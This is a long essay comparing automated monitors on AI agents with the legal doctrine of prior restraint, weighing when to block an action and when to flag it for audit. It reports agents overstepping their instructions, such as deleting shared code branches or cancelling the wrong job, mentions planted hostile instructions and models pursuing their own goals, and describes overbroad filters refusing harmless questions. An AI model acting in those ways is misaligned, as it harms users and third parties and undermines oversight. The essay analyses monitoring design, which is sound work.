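# Prior restraint and AI agents: when automated monitors should block an action and when they should flag it for later audit

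## What is the choice between blocking and flagging, and what has it to do with prior restraint?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. Companies that run agents often place an automated monitor between the agent and the outside world. When the monitor classifies an action as suspicious, it can block the action before it runs, or flag it, which means letting it run but marking it for later review. The law has long dealt with a similar choice, most extensively for speech. In American law, a prior restraint is an official order or licensing rule that forbids particular speech in advance. American courts accept such restraints much less readily than punishment after the speech.

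A routine request to a coding agent shows why the choice matters. Programmers keep their code in a shared store and split their work into branches, which are separate lines of changes that they can merge later. They usually also keep copies of some branches on their own machines. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the monitor in the company's coding agent, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the shared branches, writes a pattern that matches some of them, and issues a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic adapted the example from an internal incident log, which includes a case in which an agent did delete shared branches after misreading an instruction.

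If the monitor blocks the command, the shared branches aren't deleted. Claude Code sends the refusal back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job, such as deleting only the local copies. A user who did want the shared branches deleted has to say so more clearly.

The monitor could also hold the command, which means delaying it for a limited time until a person or a slower check decides. A user at the keyboard can decide in seconds, but one who left the agent running overnight comes back to an unfinished job.

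If the monitor only flags the command, the command deletes the branches at once and a note goes into a queue for review. The reviewer can usually get a branch back if a colleague happens to have copied it, so Anthropic's description of the deletion as irreversible is a bit strong in that case. It is about right for a branch whose only copy was in the shared store. If the monitor does nothing, the damage is the same but nobody is notified. Someone finds out when they look for their work, and by then the spare copies may be gone too.

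### Agents, monitors and the two errors

An action is a single step an agent takes that affects something outside itself, usually a call to a software tool. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents* that agents now delete files and issue payments, so they can fail in what they do as well as in what they write. An agent that runs a wrong command, rather than only suggesting it as a chatbot would, can delete somebody's files.

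A monitor is an automated check that judges an agent's actions, using either fixed rules or a second AI model. Claude Code uses both. Its fixed rules allow tools that can only read or search. They also allow edits to files inside the user's project, because version control (software that records each change to the code) lets a person review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions could reach beyond the project, so a second model decides whether to allow them before they run. Claude Code therefore checks some actions in advance and leaves others open to an audit, which is a review by people or software after the actions have run.

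A monitor can err by stopping a harmless action (a false block, or false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a miss, or false negative). Anthropic measures false blocks as a share of all harmless actions and misses as a share of all dangerous ones, and reports a trade-off between the two. For example, a rule strict enough to stop every careless deletion will also stop some deletions that the user wanted.

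A monitor can't tell from a command's wording alone whether the error would be to block it or to allow it. Stopping the branch deletion is correct if the user meant only the local copies, but it is a false block if the user meant everything, so Anthropic's monitor has to work out what the user authorized. It treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction, and counts anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. This cautious rule causes some false blocks when people phrase their requests loosely.

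Harmful actions also have different causes. Anthropic lists four:

- an agent that is too eager and goes beyond what the user would approve
- an honest mistake about what an action will affect
- hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads
- a model that pursues a goal of its own

Blocking an action protects the branches whatever caused it, so the monitor doesn't need to identify the cause. An audit usually does, because a misunderstanding and a planted instruction need different fixes. Researchers in AI control also study when to stop an action and when to review it later, for models they assume to be untrustworthy.

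### Where a check can sit

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for governing agents while they run, separates the points at which a check can operate. A check before the action can use only the current situation and the agent's proposed action. A monitor can block an action in the full sense only at this point.

A check during the action can use information that appears only as the action runs, such as the money spent so far or the content another service returns, and it can interrupt the action midway. In the branch case, if the deletions run one at a time, an interruption would leave some branches deleted and the rest safe. A single payment can't be stopped partway. A check after the action can compare the state of the world before and after, so it is good at finding side effects that nobody predicted. It can't stop the action it examines, though it can still prevent the next one.

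Besanson adds a component that passes doubtful cases to a person and holds the action until that person rules on it. Nian and colleagues describe a working gate of this kind, called Aegis, which marks each proposed action "allow", "block" or "pending", where "pending" means that a human reviewer must decide. Holds need a time limit. Besanson ties it to what he calls the reversibility window, roughly the time in which somebody can still undo the action, and his design blocks the action if the limit passes without a ruling. Engineers call this failing closed, whereas a system fails open if it lets actions run when the monitor gives no answer in time.

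He generally advises using the earliest point that works, so if a check before the action can apply a strict rule, nobody should leave that rule to a check afterwards. This seems right for a spending limit, because the proposed payment includes the amount. It helps less with the branches, because inspecting the command can't reveal what the user meant. Holding the command makes it possible to ask the user.

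The timing of a check does not determine the response, because a monitor can examine an action before it runs and still only flag it. Claude Code's monitor can respond differently at different points in a single task. When the agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the monitor can block the handover. When the second agent returns its work, the monitor reviews everything that agent did, but at most it attaches a warning to the results.

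How much an audit can achieve depends heavily on the action. Nian and colleagues give the example of a business agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later the recipient replies that the email disclosed details the business should have kept private. A check before sending could have compared the draft with the company's data rules or asked a person to approve it. An audit can still establish what happened, whether the agent broke the rules and who was responsible, but it can't undo the disclosure.

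An action's recoverable share is the part of its harm that an audit can still prevent or undo. This share is small for the email, because an audit may only be able to stop further messages of the same kind. Nearly all the harm is recoverable when the action affects a branch that three colleagues have copied.

Blocking and auditing are compatible in practice. As Nian and colleagues stress, a gate that examines each action can also create the record an auditor will later need. In their example, an agent tries to send an email, is blocked, changes the text, and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell that the first attempt was blocked.

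### Prior restraint and sanction after the fact

In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court defined a prior restraint as an order forbidding certain communications, issued before they occur. The standard example is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In 1927 a county attorney sued the publishers of *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper, after nine issues that accused local officials of tolerating gangsters. A judge forbade them to publish "any future editions". The Supreme Court struck down the state law behind the order but left the officials free to sue for libel over what the paper had already printed.

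A sanction after the fact, which speech lawyers call "subsequent punishment", is punishment or liability that follows an act. Ferris Alexander, the defendant in the 1993 case, owned more than a dozen shops and theaters that dealt in sexually explicit material. After a jury found that he had sold obscene magazines and videotapes, he received six years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and lost his businesses and almost $9 million. Alexander argued that taking the businesses was itself a prior restraint. The Court disagreed because the order penalized past sales and left him free to publish and sell, though without those assets.

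Prior restraint and later punishment differ in what the decision-maker knows at the time, as do blocking and flagging. The judge who forbade future editions of *The Saturday Press* had not read them, and a monitor that blocks a command has not seen its effects. Both act on a prediction, and if it is wrong, there is often little evidence of the mistake, because the edition never appears or the command never runs. Alexander's jury could look at the actual magazines, just as an auditor can look at which branches are missing and ask whose they were. But by the time this better evidence exists, any harm has already begun.

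A monitor that checks every action is in one respect closer to licensing, an older form of prior restraint, than to the Minnesota order. MTSU's First Amendment Encyclopedia describes prior restraint as a system in which the government reviews printed material and can prevent its publication. English printers once had to submit everything to a licenser before publication, whether or not anyone had complained, while the Minnesota order applied to one newspaper with a known record.

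That order also has a counterpart for AI agents. Suppose an audit finds that an agent deleted the wrong branches, and the company then withdraws the agent's permission to delete anything. The company has used a review of past actions to bar future ones, much as nine published issues became the ground for forbidding a tenth.

In the AI policy debates of 2026, "prior restraint" often means government approval of a whole model's release, whereas a monitor repeatedly rules on single actions after the model is in use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, applied the phrase to the White House's refusal to let Anthropic give more companies access to its Mythos model. In June, Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the government wanted GPT-5.6 released in stages, with approval customer by customer. By October, Conner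 (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, was discussing a federal framework that the administration had not published. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, analyze such approval rules as "administrative" prior restraints, which they think courts would probably allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are speech, but wants any licensing system to carry First Amendment protections regardless.

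### Where the comparison stops

The publishers of *The Saturday Press* had a constitutional right to publish, whereas the comparison with monitors assumes that an AI agent has no speech rights of its own. That assumption probably fits American law. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect text that people use language models to create, but not to give the models rights of their own. A block can still interfere with the user's speech if it stops the agent from sending a message the user wanted to send. Many of the actions that monitors stop, such as deleting a branch or paying an invoice, are not speech in any ordinary sense, so the special protections of speech law do not automatically apply to them.

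The blocker is usually a company rather than a state. *Near* concerns the protection of the press from invasion "by state action", and a private firm that stops its own agent from running a command is not normally engaged in state action. It is more like an employer who requires a second signature on large payments. Unlike publishers under a court order, users of Claude Code can also adjust the monitor by telling it which systems to trust, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to allow, or they can work without it.

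Flagging is also weaker than punishment. A flag starts an inquiry, and who receives it and what they can do about it determine whether anything follows that could work as a sanction. In speech law, the threat of a libel suit or a prison term is supposed to deter the speaker, but it is not obvious what would deter an agent.

The interests still at stake are those of users, operators (the businesses that run the agents) and third parties who may not know that an agent is involved. These interests can conflict over a single command. In another case adapted from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If that was the right job, the user would have lost only a little time naming it properly after the monitor blocked the deletion,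 but if it was the wrong one and the monitor allowed the deletion, a stranger might have lost their work and the operator would have had to explain why.

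## Why does the law distrust restraint before the act?

The American rule against prior restraint grew out of the licensing of printers in England. *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, a 1955 law review article by Emerson, begins its history in 1501, when Pope Alexander VI banned unlicensed printing. For almost two centuries, English monarchs, courts and parliaments issued increasingly complicated rules about who could print and what they could print.

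Under the Licensing Act of 1662, a printer had to enter each work with the Stationers' Company, a government monopoly, and get a license from a state or church official. The Act capped the number of master printers at twenty. Officers could search houses and shops for suspect papers, though not the houses of peers.

John Milton had attacked an earlier version of this system in *Areopagitica* (1644). He argued, among other things, that reading every manuscript in the country would be so tedious that people with the judgment to do it well would avoid the licenser's job, leaving it to the ignorant, the careless or the greedy.

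Licensing ended in 1695, when the House of Commons refused to renew the Act. According to the historian Macaulay, whom Emerson quotes, the Commons complained about petty charges, house searches and restrictions on trade, and didn't discuss whether unlicensed printing was good or bad for society. Mayton (1982), in *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process*, quotes another of their complaints, that the Act banned "offensive" books without saying what made a book offensive. Publishing attacks on the government remained a crime, known as seditious libel, and prosecutors used the charge more often and more harshly than before.

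In the 1760s, the jurist William Blackstone wrote that liberty of the press "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications". Anyone may publish, but a person who publishes something illegal "must take the consequence of his own temerity". Blackstone accepted punishment after a fair trial. He objected to licensing because it subjected everyone's opinions to one man's prejudices.

This principle offers little protection by itself. In 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, with up to two years in prison and a $2,000 fine. A House committee defended the law with Blackstone's argument that the press was still free because people were punished only after they had published. James Madison, the main author of the First Amendment, called that reasoning a mockery. The Supreme Court settled the question in Madison's favor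 only in the twentieth century. American courts now limit sanctions after publication, and the rule against prior restraint applies in addition to those limits. Emerson explains that the rule concerns the method of control and not the content, so it can forbid officials to block speech in advance even if they may lawfully punish it later.

### *Near v. Minnesota*

The U.S. Supreme Court first used the rule to strike down a law in *Near*. A 1925 Minnesota statute treated a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A judge could suppress such a paper by injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Disobeying an injunction is contempt of court, and in Minnesota it could bring a $1,000 fine or a year in jail.

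Jay Near and Howard Guilford, the publishers of *The Saturday Press*, had aimed most of their accusations at the police chief, in articles with a strong antisemitic streak. Gangsters shot Guilford after the first issue. The county attorney who brought the suit was also one of the paper's targets. He did not allege that any article was false, and he did not have to prove it. The publishers could defend themselves only by proving that the articles were true and that they had printed them "with good motives and for justifiable ends". Near offered no evidence, and the judge made the ban permanent.

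The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes looked at how the statute worked in practice. To criticize an official again, Near would have to satisfy a judge about the new article or risk jail, which Hughes called "of the essence of censorship". Hughes also worried that a legislature that could demand proof of truth and good motives could also decide which ends were justifiable, and that from there it would be a short step to complete censorship.

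Hughes accepted that reckless accusations do harm and can provoke violence, but he thought a power to prevent publication would be the greater evil, especially when the speech criticized officials. He left room for exceptions, such as blocking publication of troop movements in wartime.

The four dissenters had a reasonable argument. Justice Butler pointed out that Minnesota had no licenser who had to approve *The Saturday Press* before it came out, and that the injunction followed nine actual issues. Near could also go on publishing a newspaper, so long as it wasn't malicious, scandalous or defamatory. Emerson concedes that this was formally a system of punishment after the fact. He answers that the judge could jail a publisher without a jury for breaking a very loose rule, so a publisher who wanted to avoid prison would clear doubtful articles with the judge first. That answer is persuasive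 for an order as vague as this one but less so for an order that names a single article, and much of the later scholarly dispute is about orders of the second kind. Meyerson (2001), in *Rewriting Near v. Minnesota*, calls the decision both a missed opportunity and a major step toward free expression, and tries to supply a complete definition of prior restraint.

### From threats to gag orders

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a book distributor named Silverstein withdrew books without being ordered to. Rhode Island's Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth had sent him lists of books that it considered unfit for young readers. The notices reminded him that the Commission could recommend prosecution, and a police officer would visit to ask what he had done about the books. Silverstein testified that he preferred withdrawing them to "some sort of a court action".

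The Court held that the scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The Commission listed books without first giving Silverstein a hearing, and no judge reviewed the list afterwards, so nothing protected the books that were legal. Justice Brennan wrote that any system of prior restraint comes to the Court with "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". Justice Harlan dissented because Silverstein could have ignored the notices, waited for a prosecution and defended the books at trial.

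In *Southeastern Promotions v. Conrad* (1975), a promoter asked to stage the musical *Hair* in a theater that the city of Chattanooga leased. The board in charge refused because it had heard that the show contained nudity and obscenity, though none of its members had seen it or read the script.

The Court ruled for the promoter without deciding whether *Hair* was obscene. Ten years earlier, *Freedman v. Maryland* had required film censors to seek a prompt ruling from a judge, and the Court now applied the same requirement to the theater. The board had instead left the promoter to go to court, and more than five months passed before a judge ruled on the merits. Justice Blackmun reasoned that it is hard to know in advance what a person will say, and that the line between legal and illegal speech is often so fine that a censor will frequently get it wrong. He wrote that a free society would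 rather punish the few who break the law than "throttle them and all others beforehand".

*Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976) involved a conflict between freedom of the press and a defendant's right to a fair trial. In October 1975 a man murdered six members of a family in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people. The police arrested Erwin Simants, and Judge Hugh Stuart ordered the press not to report his confession or other strongly incriminating facts until the court had chosen a jury.

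All nine justices voted against the order. Chief Justice Burger asked how much harmful publicity there would have been, whether milder measures could have protected the trial, and whether the order could work. Judge Stuart could have moved or postponed the trial, or questioned potential jurors about what they had read. In a town that small, rumors would spread despite the order and might do more damage than accurate news. Stuart was also guessing how the coverage would affect the jurors, since nobody had picked them yet.

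Burger added that a criminal penalty takes effect only after the trial and the appeals, whereas a prior restraint takes effect at once. If the threat of punishment "chills" speech, he wrote, a prior restraint "freezes" it, at least for a time. In this case, a jury had convicted Simants and the order had expired by the time the Court ruled in June 1976, so the newspapers won too late for the ruling to help them cover the story.

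These decisions still allow some requirements to ask permission first. According to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, a city may require a permit for a march or meeting if the official who grants it considers only time, place and manner. The official may therefore stop two parades from using the same street at once, but may not choose between them based on their message.

### Why would a restraint be worse than a punishment?

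The judges' reasons are scattered over many opinions, and Emerson tried to collect and extend them. He was thinking mainly of executive licensing, in which an official must approve a work before it appears.

He starts with the breadth of licensing. A licenser examines every work, while a prosecutor examines only the few that draw complaints. Suppose publishers bring out 10,000 lawful books in a year and 100 draw complaints. If the licenser and the prosecutor each wrongly condemn 2 percent of what they examine, the licenser suppresses 200 lawful books and the prosecutor wrongly prosecutes two.

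Emerson doesn't expect the error rates to be equal, though, because banning a work is much easier than winning a conviction. A prosecutor must find money, staff and time, and considers the trouble a trial will cause the defendant. A licenser can refuse with little effort, and the author then has to get the decision changed. Emerson argues that, on the same facts, officials will suppress a work in advance more readily than they will punish it afterwards.

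Licensers can do harm by taking too long, even when they eventually approve the work. A pamphlet about an election is worth little after the vote, and a film awaiting approval ties up a large investment.

An applicant for a license also has fewer procedural protections than a criminal defendant, who has a jury, a presumption of innocence and strict rules of evidence. An official decides the application, and any judge who later reviews the decision tends to defer to that official's expertise. Most of this happens out of public view, so a pattern of bad decisions can go unnoticed for years. Emerson admits that secrecy sometimes suits people, since an obscenity trial publicizes the book.

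He considers the job's effect on the censor the most important reason. "The function of the censor is to censor," he writes, and a censor who finds nothing to suppress seems to have no purpose. Mayton's examples include a Memphis film censor who banned scenes of train robberies, apparently because robbers had once held him up on a train. Schmidt, in *Prior Restraint and Censorship*, adds that officials who review everything in bulk tend to suppress material when in doubt. The incentives probably matter more than the censor's character. A licenser will get complaints from the whole town for passing a scandalous book, but mainly from the author for banning a harmless one.

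Some publishers like licensing because they learn whether they may publish a work before they risk a prison sentence. Emerson accepts that this benefits them, but he argues that the public loses the work of bolder people who would have taken the risk, and that a habit of asking permission is bad for a democracy. He also concedes that a ruthless government with severe criminal penalties could silence more speech than a licenser would.

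Much of this applies poorly to injunctions. A judge sees only the disputes that someone brings to court, usually hears both sides, and has no career interest in banning things. Vincent Blasi addressed this difficulty in *Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint* (Minnesota Law Review, 1981) by looking for faults that licensing and injunctions share.

One reason is that restraint is easy to overuse. Licensing and injunctions give people who want to stop speech a quick and fairly easy way to do it, so they will use them in cases where they would never have bothered with a prosecution. Another reason is that the licenser or judge must decide before the work reaches its audience, and so has to guess how readers will react and how much harm will follow. By the time of a trial after publication, it is often clear that the speech did very little harm. In *Nebraska Press*, for example, the judge had to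 guess how news coverage would affect jurors who had not yet been chosen.

Blasi's remaining objection is moral. Under ordinary criminal law, citizens read the rules, decide what to do and answer for the result. Under a licensing system, the state treats speakers as dangerous from the start and presumes to decide for them. Blasi thinks this distrust is out of place in a society that values independent judgment, even if the licenser is lenient. Better-trained licensers wouldn't answer his objection, because it doesn't depend on how often they make mistakes.

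### What happens to someone who disobeys an injunction?

One legal rule makes injunctions much harsher than they look. In April 1963, civil rights leaders including Martin Luther King Jr. and Wyatt Tee Walker planned marches in Birmingham, Alabama, where a city ordinance required a permit. A city commissioner had already told one of their colleagues that they would never get a permit. Two days before Good Friday, a state judge who had heard only from the city's lawyers issued an injunction against marching without one.

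The leaders marched on Good Friday and again on Easter Sunday. The judge found them in contempt and sentenced each to five days in jail and a $50 fine. He refused to consider their argument that the injunction and the ordinance were unconstitutional.

In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the sentences by five votes to four. Justice Stewart acknowledged serious constitutional doubts about the ordinance, but the Court held that the marchers could not use the injunction's invalidity as a defense because they had not asked a court to lift it before they disobeyed it. Lawyers call this the collateral bar rule, because it bars a "collateral" attack on the order, meaning one made in a separate proceeding instead of on appeal. The Court left room for exceptions, for example if an order is transparently invalid or courts have obstructed attempts to challenge it.

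Two years later the Court overturned the conviction of Fred Shuttlesworth, one of the same leaders, whom the city had prosecuted under the ordinance itself for the Good Friday march. The Court found the ordinance unconstitutional and said that a person faced with such a licensing law may ignore it "with impunity". Yet marchers who had broken an injunction based on that ordinance went to jail for the same march.

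A speaker who is confident that a criminal statute is invalid can speak first and challenge the law at trial. Under an injunction, the speaker usually has to get a court to lift the order before speaking. Even a successful challenge can come too late for a march planned for Easter or a newspaper story about a current trial.

### The critics

Several scholars think the doctrine groups the wrong things together. Stephen Barnett, in *The Puzzle of Prior Restraint* (1977), saw the collateral bar rule, which stops a speaker who defies an injunction from contesting it afterwards, as the main thing that makes an injunction worse than a criminal law. If courts dropped the bar in speech cases, an injunction would work much like a criminal statute addressed to one person. On this view, the sensible reform is to change the bar, and the problem with the bar does not justify presuming that all injunctions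 against speech are invalid.

John Jeffries went further in *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983), proposing that courts stop using prior restraint as a separate category. He agreed that licensing deserves suspicion because it covers so much speech and gives officials so much discretion, but he argued that courts can address those faults directly, as they do when a criminal statute is too broad. An injunction typically specifies exactly what one party may not do, so it is often clearer than a statute.

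Scordato (1989) objects to counting injunctions as prior restraints. Like a criminal law, an injunction threatens a penalty that a court imposes after the speech. It doesn't physically prevent anyone from speaking. He would reserve the term for restraints that do, such as seizing printed copies before anyone can read them.

Mayton makes the most ambitious claim, that punishment afterwards silences more speech than a narrow injunction, which reverses the usual ranking. His argument starts from how a cautious person responds to a threat. Suppose a bookshop expects to earn $300 from a book, and there is a 1 percent chance of a prosecution that would cost $50,000 to fight, win or lose. The expected cost is $500, so the owner drops the book, even if every court would have found it legal. Other owners make the same calculation and can easily replace the book with something safer, so the shelves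 stay full and the loss is hard to see.

To get an injunction against a book, the government must go to court, identify the book and persuade a judge that it is unlawful. Mayton thinks this expense is a good thing, because it limits how many books the government will try to ban. The threat of prosecution, by contrast, can silence thousands of people at almost no cost to the state, and no judge reviews the result because there is no case.

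In one of his examples, an Atlanta district attorney prosecuted sellers of sexual material so persistently that distributors agreed to stop selling it if the prosecutor dropped about forty pending cases, because they could not afford to keep defending themselves. In another, from New York in the late 1920s, a theater that put on an obscene play could lose a whole season, and even a hint from the prosecutor was enough to make an owner withdraw a play.

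Mayton reads *Bantam Books* the same way. Silverstein pulled his books because he feared a trial, so in Mayton's view the Court condemned the effects of punishment after the fact and called them a prior restraint. Mayton seems right about how the fear worked, but the Commission also told Silverstein which titles would bring trouble and sent a policeman to check. Under a general obscenity law, Silverstein would have had to guess which titles were risky, and he might have taken more chances.

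Mayton thinks the underlying problem is vagueness. When people can't tell exactly what a law forbids, they also avoid things it allows. He therefore accepts punishment after the fact when a law forbids something measurable, such as campaign contributions above the federal limit, which was then $1,000 per candidate per election for an individual. A donor could give exactly $1,000 without worrying, but obscenity has no comparable measure that would let a speaker stay just within the law.

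He also answers the standard objections. An injunction freezes speech more effectively than a statute does, but it applies to one item, after a hearing, while a statute chills everyone who is unsure what it means. Critics of injunctions object that the public never gets to read the banned work, but this is also true of work that a publisher drops out of fear. The protections of a criminal trial do little for people who keep quiet to avoid one. Justice Frankfurter had made a similar point in *Kingsley Books v. Brown* (1957). He wrote that a bookseller facing an injunction gets a ruling on a specific book and risks punishment only by ignoring it, while a bookseller facing a criminal law must fear prosecution without warning.

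Hunter (1982), in *Toward a Better Understanding of the Prior Restraint Doctrine*, replied that Mayton's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Mayton considers injunctions issued after a full and fair hearing. But judges issue many injunctions as temporary orders, in a hurry and sometimes after hearing only one side, and the collateral bar rule may apply to these too. Mayton concedes that these concerns are "well-taken" for temporary orders, but points out that the Supreme Court has since required such orders to be short and has restricted orders made without notice to the speaker. These limits help, but they wouldn't do much for a rally planned for the same evening.

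Another problem with Mayton's comparison is that a government that finds it easier to get injunctions doesn't normally repeal its criminal laws in exchange. The cautious bookseller would still be afraid, and the bold one would now face an injunction too. Mayton's scheme would silence less speech overall only if courts also cut back criminal punishment for speech. He wants them to do so, but that is a much larger reform than changing how they treat injunctions.

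Mayton and Blasi can both be right about how much effort the government needs to suppress speech, because they make different comparisons. Blasi compares one injunction with one prosecution and finds that the injunction takes less effort. Mayton compares an injunction with a criminal law that keeps people silent without any prosecution, and that takes even less effort than the injunction.

Which method suppresses more speech depends on the speakers and on how clear the law is. A cautious distributor like Silverstein may be better off with a precise ruling on each book. Near and Guilford kept publishing after gangsters had shot one of them, so a libel law would not have silenced them, and the injunction deprived the public of everything they would have printed. Mayton supports his claim with cases and an economic argument but doesn't measure how much speech each method suppresses, so the general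 ranking remains uncertain. The critics are most convincing about narrow, final injunctions issued after a full hearing. Most of them don't challenge the old suspicion of licensing, and those who do make a weak case.

### A book manuscript in Texas

Temporary orders still test the doctrine hardest. In 2025, Toni Marek was about to release *Saving PTK*, a book critical of the leadership of Phi Theta Kappa, an honor society for students at two-year colleges, when the society sued in Victoria County, Texas. The court did not hear from Marek before granting a temporary restraining order that forbade her to distribute the manuscript.

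Marek was in a better position under the order than Walker had been. In *Ex parte Tucci* (1993), the Texas Supreme Court had freed protesters jailed for disobeying an order that violated their right to free expression. Marek might therefore have had a defense if she had published anyway, but she would still have risked jail.

The order lasted at least a week. On April 15, 2025, after a hearing with both sides, the same court dissolved it and refused the society's request for a longer injunction. That ruling left Marek free to publish, though the dispute went on to a Texas court of appeals.

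## Which of those reasons hold when software blocks an AI agent?

Filters on websites and social networks have blocked human speech for years, and they are the nearest existing case to a monitor on an AI agent. Lawyers have argued about whether such filters amount to prior restraint.

### Filters on human speech

*Old School/New School Speech Regulation* (Balkin, 2014) argues that governments increasingly control speech through the companies that carry it. As well as threatening a speaker directly, a government can now threaten a search engine, a payment service or an internet provider, which then blocks the speaker on the government's behalf. Balkin calls this collateral censorship. His later essay *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) explains why these companies block too much. A newspaper will defend what its reporters write because it has a stake in it, but a platform with millions of users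 loses almost nothing by silencing one of them and may have to pay if it carries something illegal.

Balkin thinks filters reproduce most of the faults of licensing. A filter checks everything, blocks without a hearing and leaves the speaker to get the block lifted. Its criteria are often secret, and most people never notice that anything is missing. Operators may deliberately choose a filter that blocks too broadly, because a crude filter costs less than a careful one.

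In one of his cases, U.S. customs officials seized the web address of Dajaz1, a hip-hop site that they suspected of helping people infringe copyright. The artists themselves had given the site the disputed links. The government got the order extended several times in secret, without hearing from the site, and kept it offline for a year before deciding that it had no grounds to prosecute. Officials made that mistake, but a software filter also decides without hearing from the other side.

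American courts have sometimes applied the doctrine of prior restraint to blocking by private companies. *HLR Free Speech Symposium* (2014), notes from the event where Balkin presented his argument, includes law professor Dawn Nunziato's account of *CDT v. Pappert* (2004). A Pennsylvania law required internet providers to block child pornography after a court order or just an informal notice from the attorney general. The court held that this was an unlawful prior restraint because the publishers got no notice or hearing, even though the material was illegal and private companies did the blocking.

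Armijo argues in the *William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal* that when a platform filters on its own initiative, the filtering is itself protected speech, so users have no First Amendment claim against it. He still wants platforms to give users notice and a way to object, because filtering before publication works so much like a prior restraint. The same approach suits monitors on AI agents, since the reasons behind the prior restraint doctrine may be good ones even for companies it doesn't bind.

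The failures of filters in 2020 are weak evidence about today's filters, because models have improved enormously since then. *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression* (Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2020) describes the filters of the time as crude. Tumblr's ban on nudity caught many kinds of innocent pictures, and the team behind Google's tool for spotting "toxic" comments advised against using it for automatic moderation.

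Their other objections don't depend on accuracy. Stopping a post in advance is prior restraint however good the filter is, and a person whose post it wrongly stops still needs an explanation and an appeal. Engineers judge a filter by its overall error rate, but what matters in the law of rights is whether each decision was correct. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach add that even a well-optimized system can make moderation harder to understand and can hide the political choices in it. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, Gillespie (2020) doubts that platforms should automate moderation even if they could do it effectively. Llansó and colleagues acknowledge that people broadly accept automatic screening for spam, malware and images of child abuse.

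The European Union's highest court took a more permissive view in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022). A 2019 EU directive makes platforms liable for copyrighted works that users upload unless, among other things, the platforms try to keep out works that the owners have identified. In practice, large platforms can do this only with automatic filters. Poland objected that filters would stop lawful uploads and that algorithms would decide before anyone had seen the content (reprinted in IPPT's *CJEU*, 2022).

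The court agreed that the duty restricts free expression but upheld it because of the safeguards in the directive. Copyright owners must first supply the relevant information. Platforms don't have to block content if they could establish that it's illegal only by making an independent assessment, and users can complain about mistakes. The court also said that a filter which might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. This test is demanding, because a parody of a song can contain much of the original and still be legal. According to TorrentFreak's *‘Upload Filters’ Don’t Violate Freedom of Expression, Advocate General Finds*, the court's adviser in the case wrote that the legislature had treated false positives as more serious than false negatives. The judges did not examine how well any actual filter met the test.

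### Who pays for a wrong block?

The worry that officials will overuse a restraint that is easy to impose applies fully to monitors. A licenser had to read the book, but a monitor can block an action with almost no effort. Flagging the action creates work for a reviewer, while blocking it requires no further review. If a monitor finds 200 doubtful actions a day and each takes five minutes to review, flagging them all uses nearly 17 hours of reviewers' time. Blocking them all shifts the burden to the users whose work has stopped, so an operator who wants to save money will be tempted to block.

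The censor's one-sided incentives apply only partly to software. The people who set a monitor's threshold have careers to protect, as a censor does. But a business that uses an agent to pay its own invoices loses money both when the agent pays a fraudster and when the monitor stops a payment that a supplier needed. Unlike Emerson's censor, the business has a reason to care about both errors.

A company that sells agents to other people is more like the platform Balkin describes. One disaster may put the company's name in the news, while false blocks waste a few minutes for each of thousands of customers, so the company has a reason to block too much. But annoyed customers can leave for a competitor or turn the monitor off, which could even lead to too little blocking.

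Government pressure can remove that balance. In *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* (2026), SpeechMap, a project that measures which topics AI models refuse to discuss, describes the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When the model came out in June, journalists found that harmless questions such as "what are mitochondria" could trigger the filters and send the user to a weaker model. An export-control order then led Anthropic to suspend the model for nineteen days. It returned with filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, at thresholds the Commerce Department had reviewed.

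SpeechMap argues that Anthropic can no longer loosen those filters, whatever its users want. This is plausible, because keeping a filter too strict only annoys customers, while loosening it risks another suspension. But the negotiations were private, so SpeechMap can't show which changes the government demanded. These filters act on whole topics of conversation, but the incentive would be the same for filters that act on single actions.

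### What can a check know before the act?

Blasi's point that a censor has to guess at the consequences has an exact counterpart in computer science. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a step that would break the rule. Such a monitor has information about the past and the proposed step. It has none about later steps, or about what the program might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

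- The rule judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it to other possible runs.
- Nothing that happens later can repair a breach. If the steps so far, τ, break the rule, then τ followed by any continuation σ breaks it too.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step. For some finite number i, the first i steps are already a breach.

Computer scientists call such rules "safety properties", meaning roughly that some specified bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block any attempt to send.

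By contrast, if the rule is that a seller must deliver once a customer has paid, the monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller deliver. If the seller does nothing, there is no step at which the rule is definitely broken, because the seller could still deliver next.

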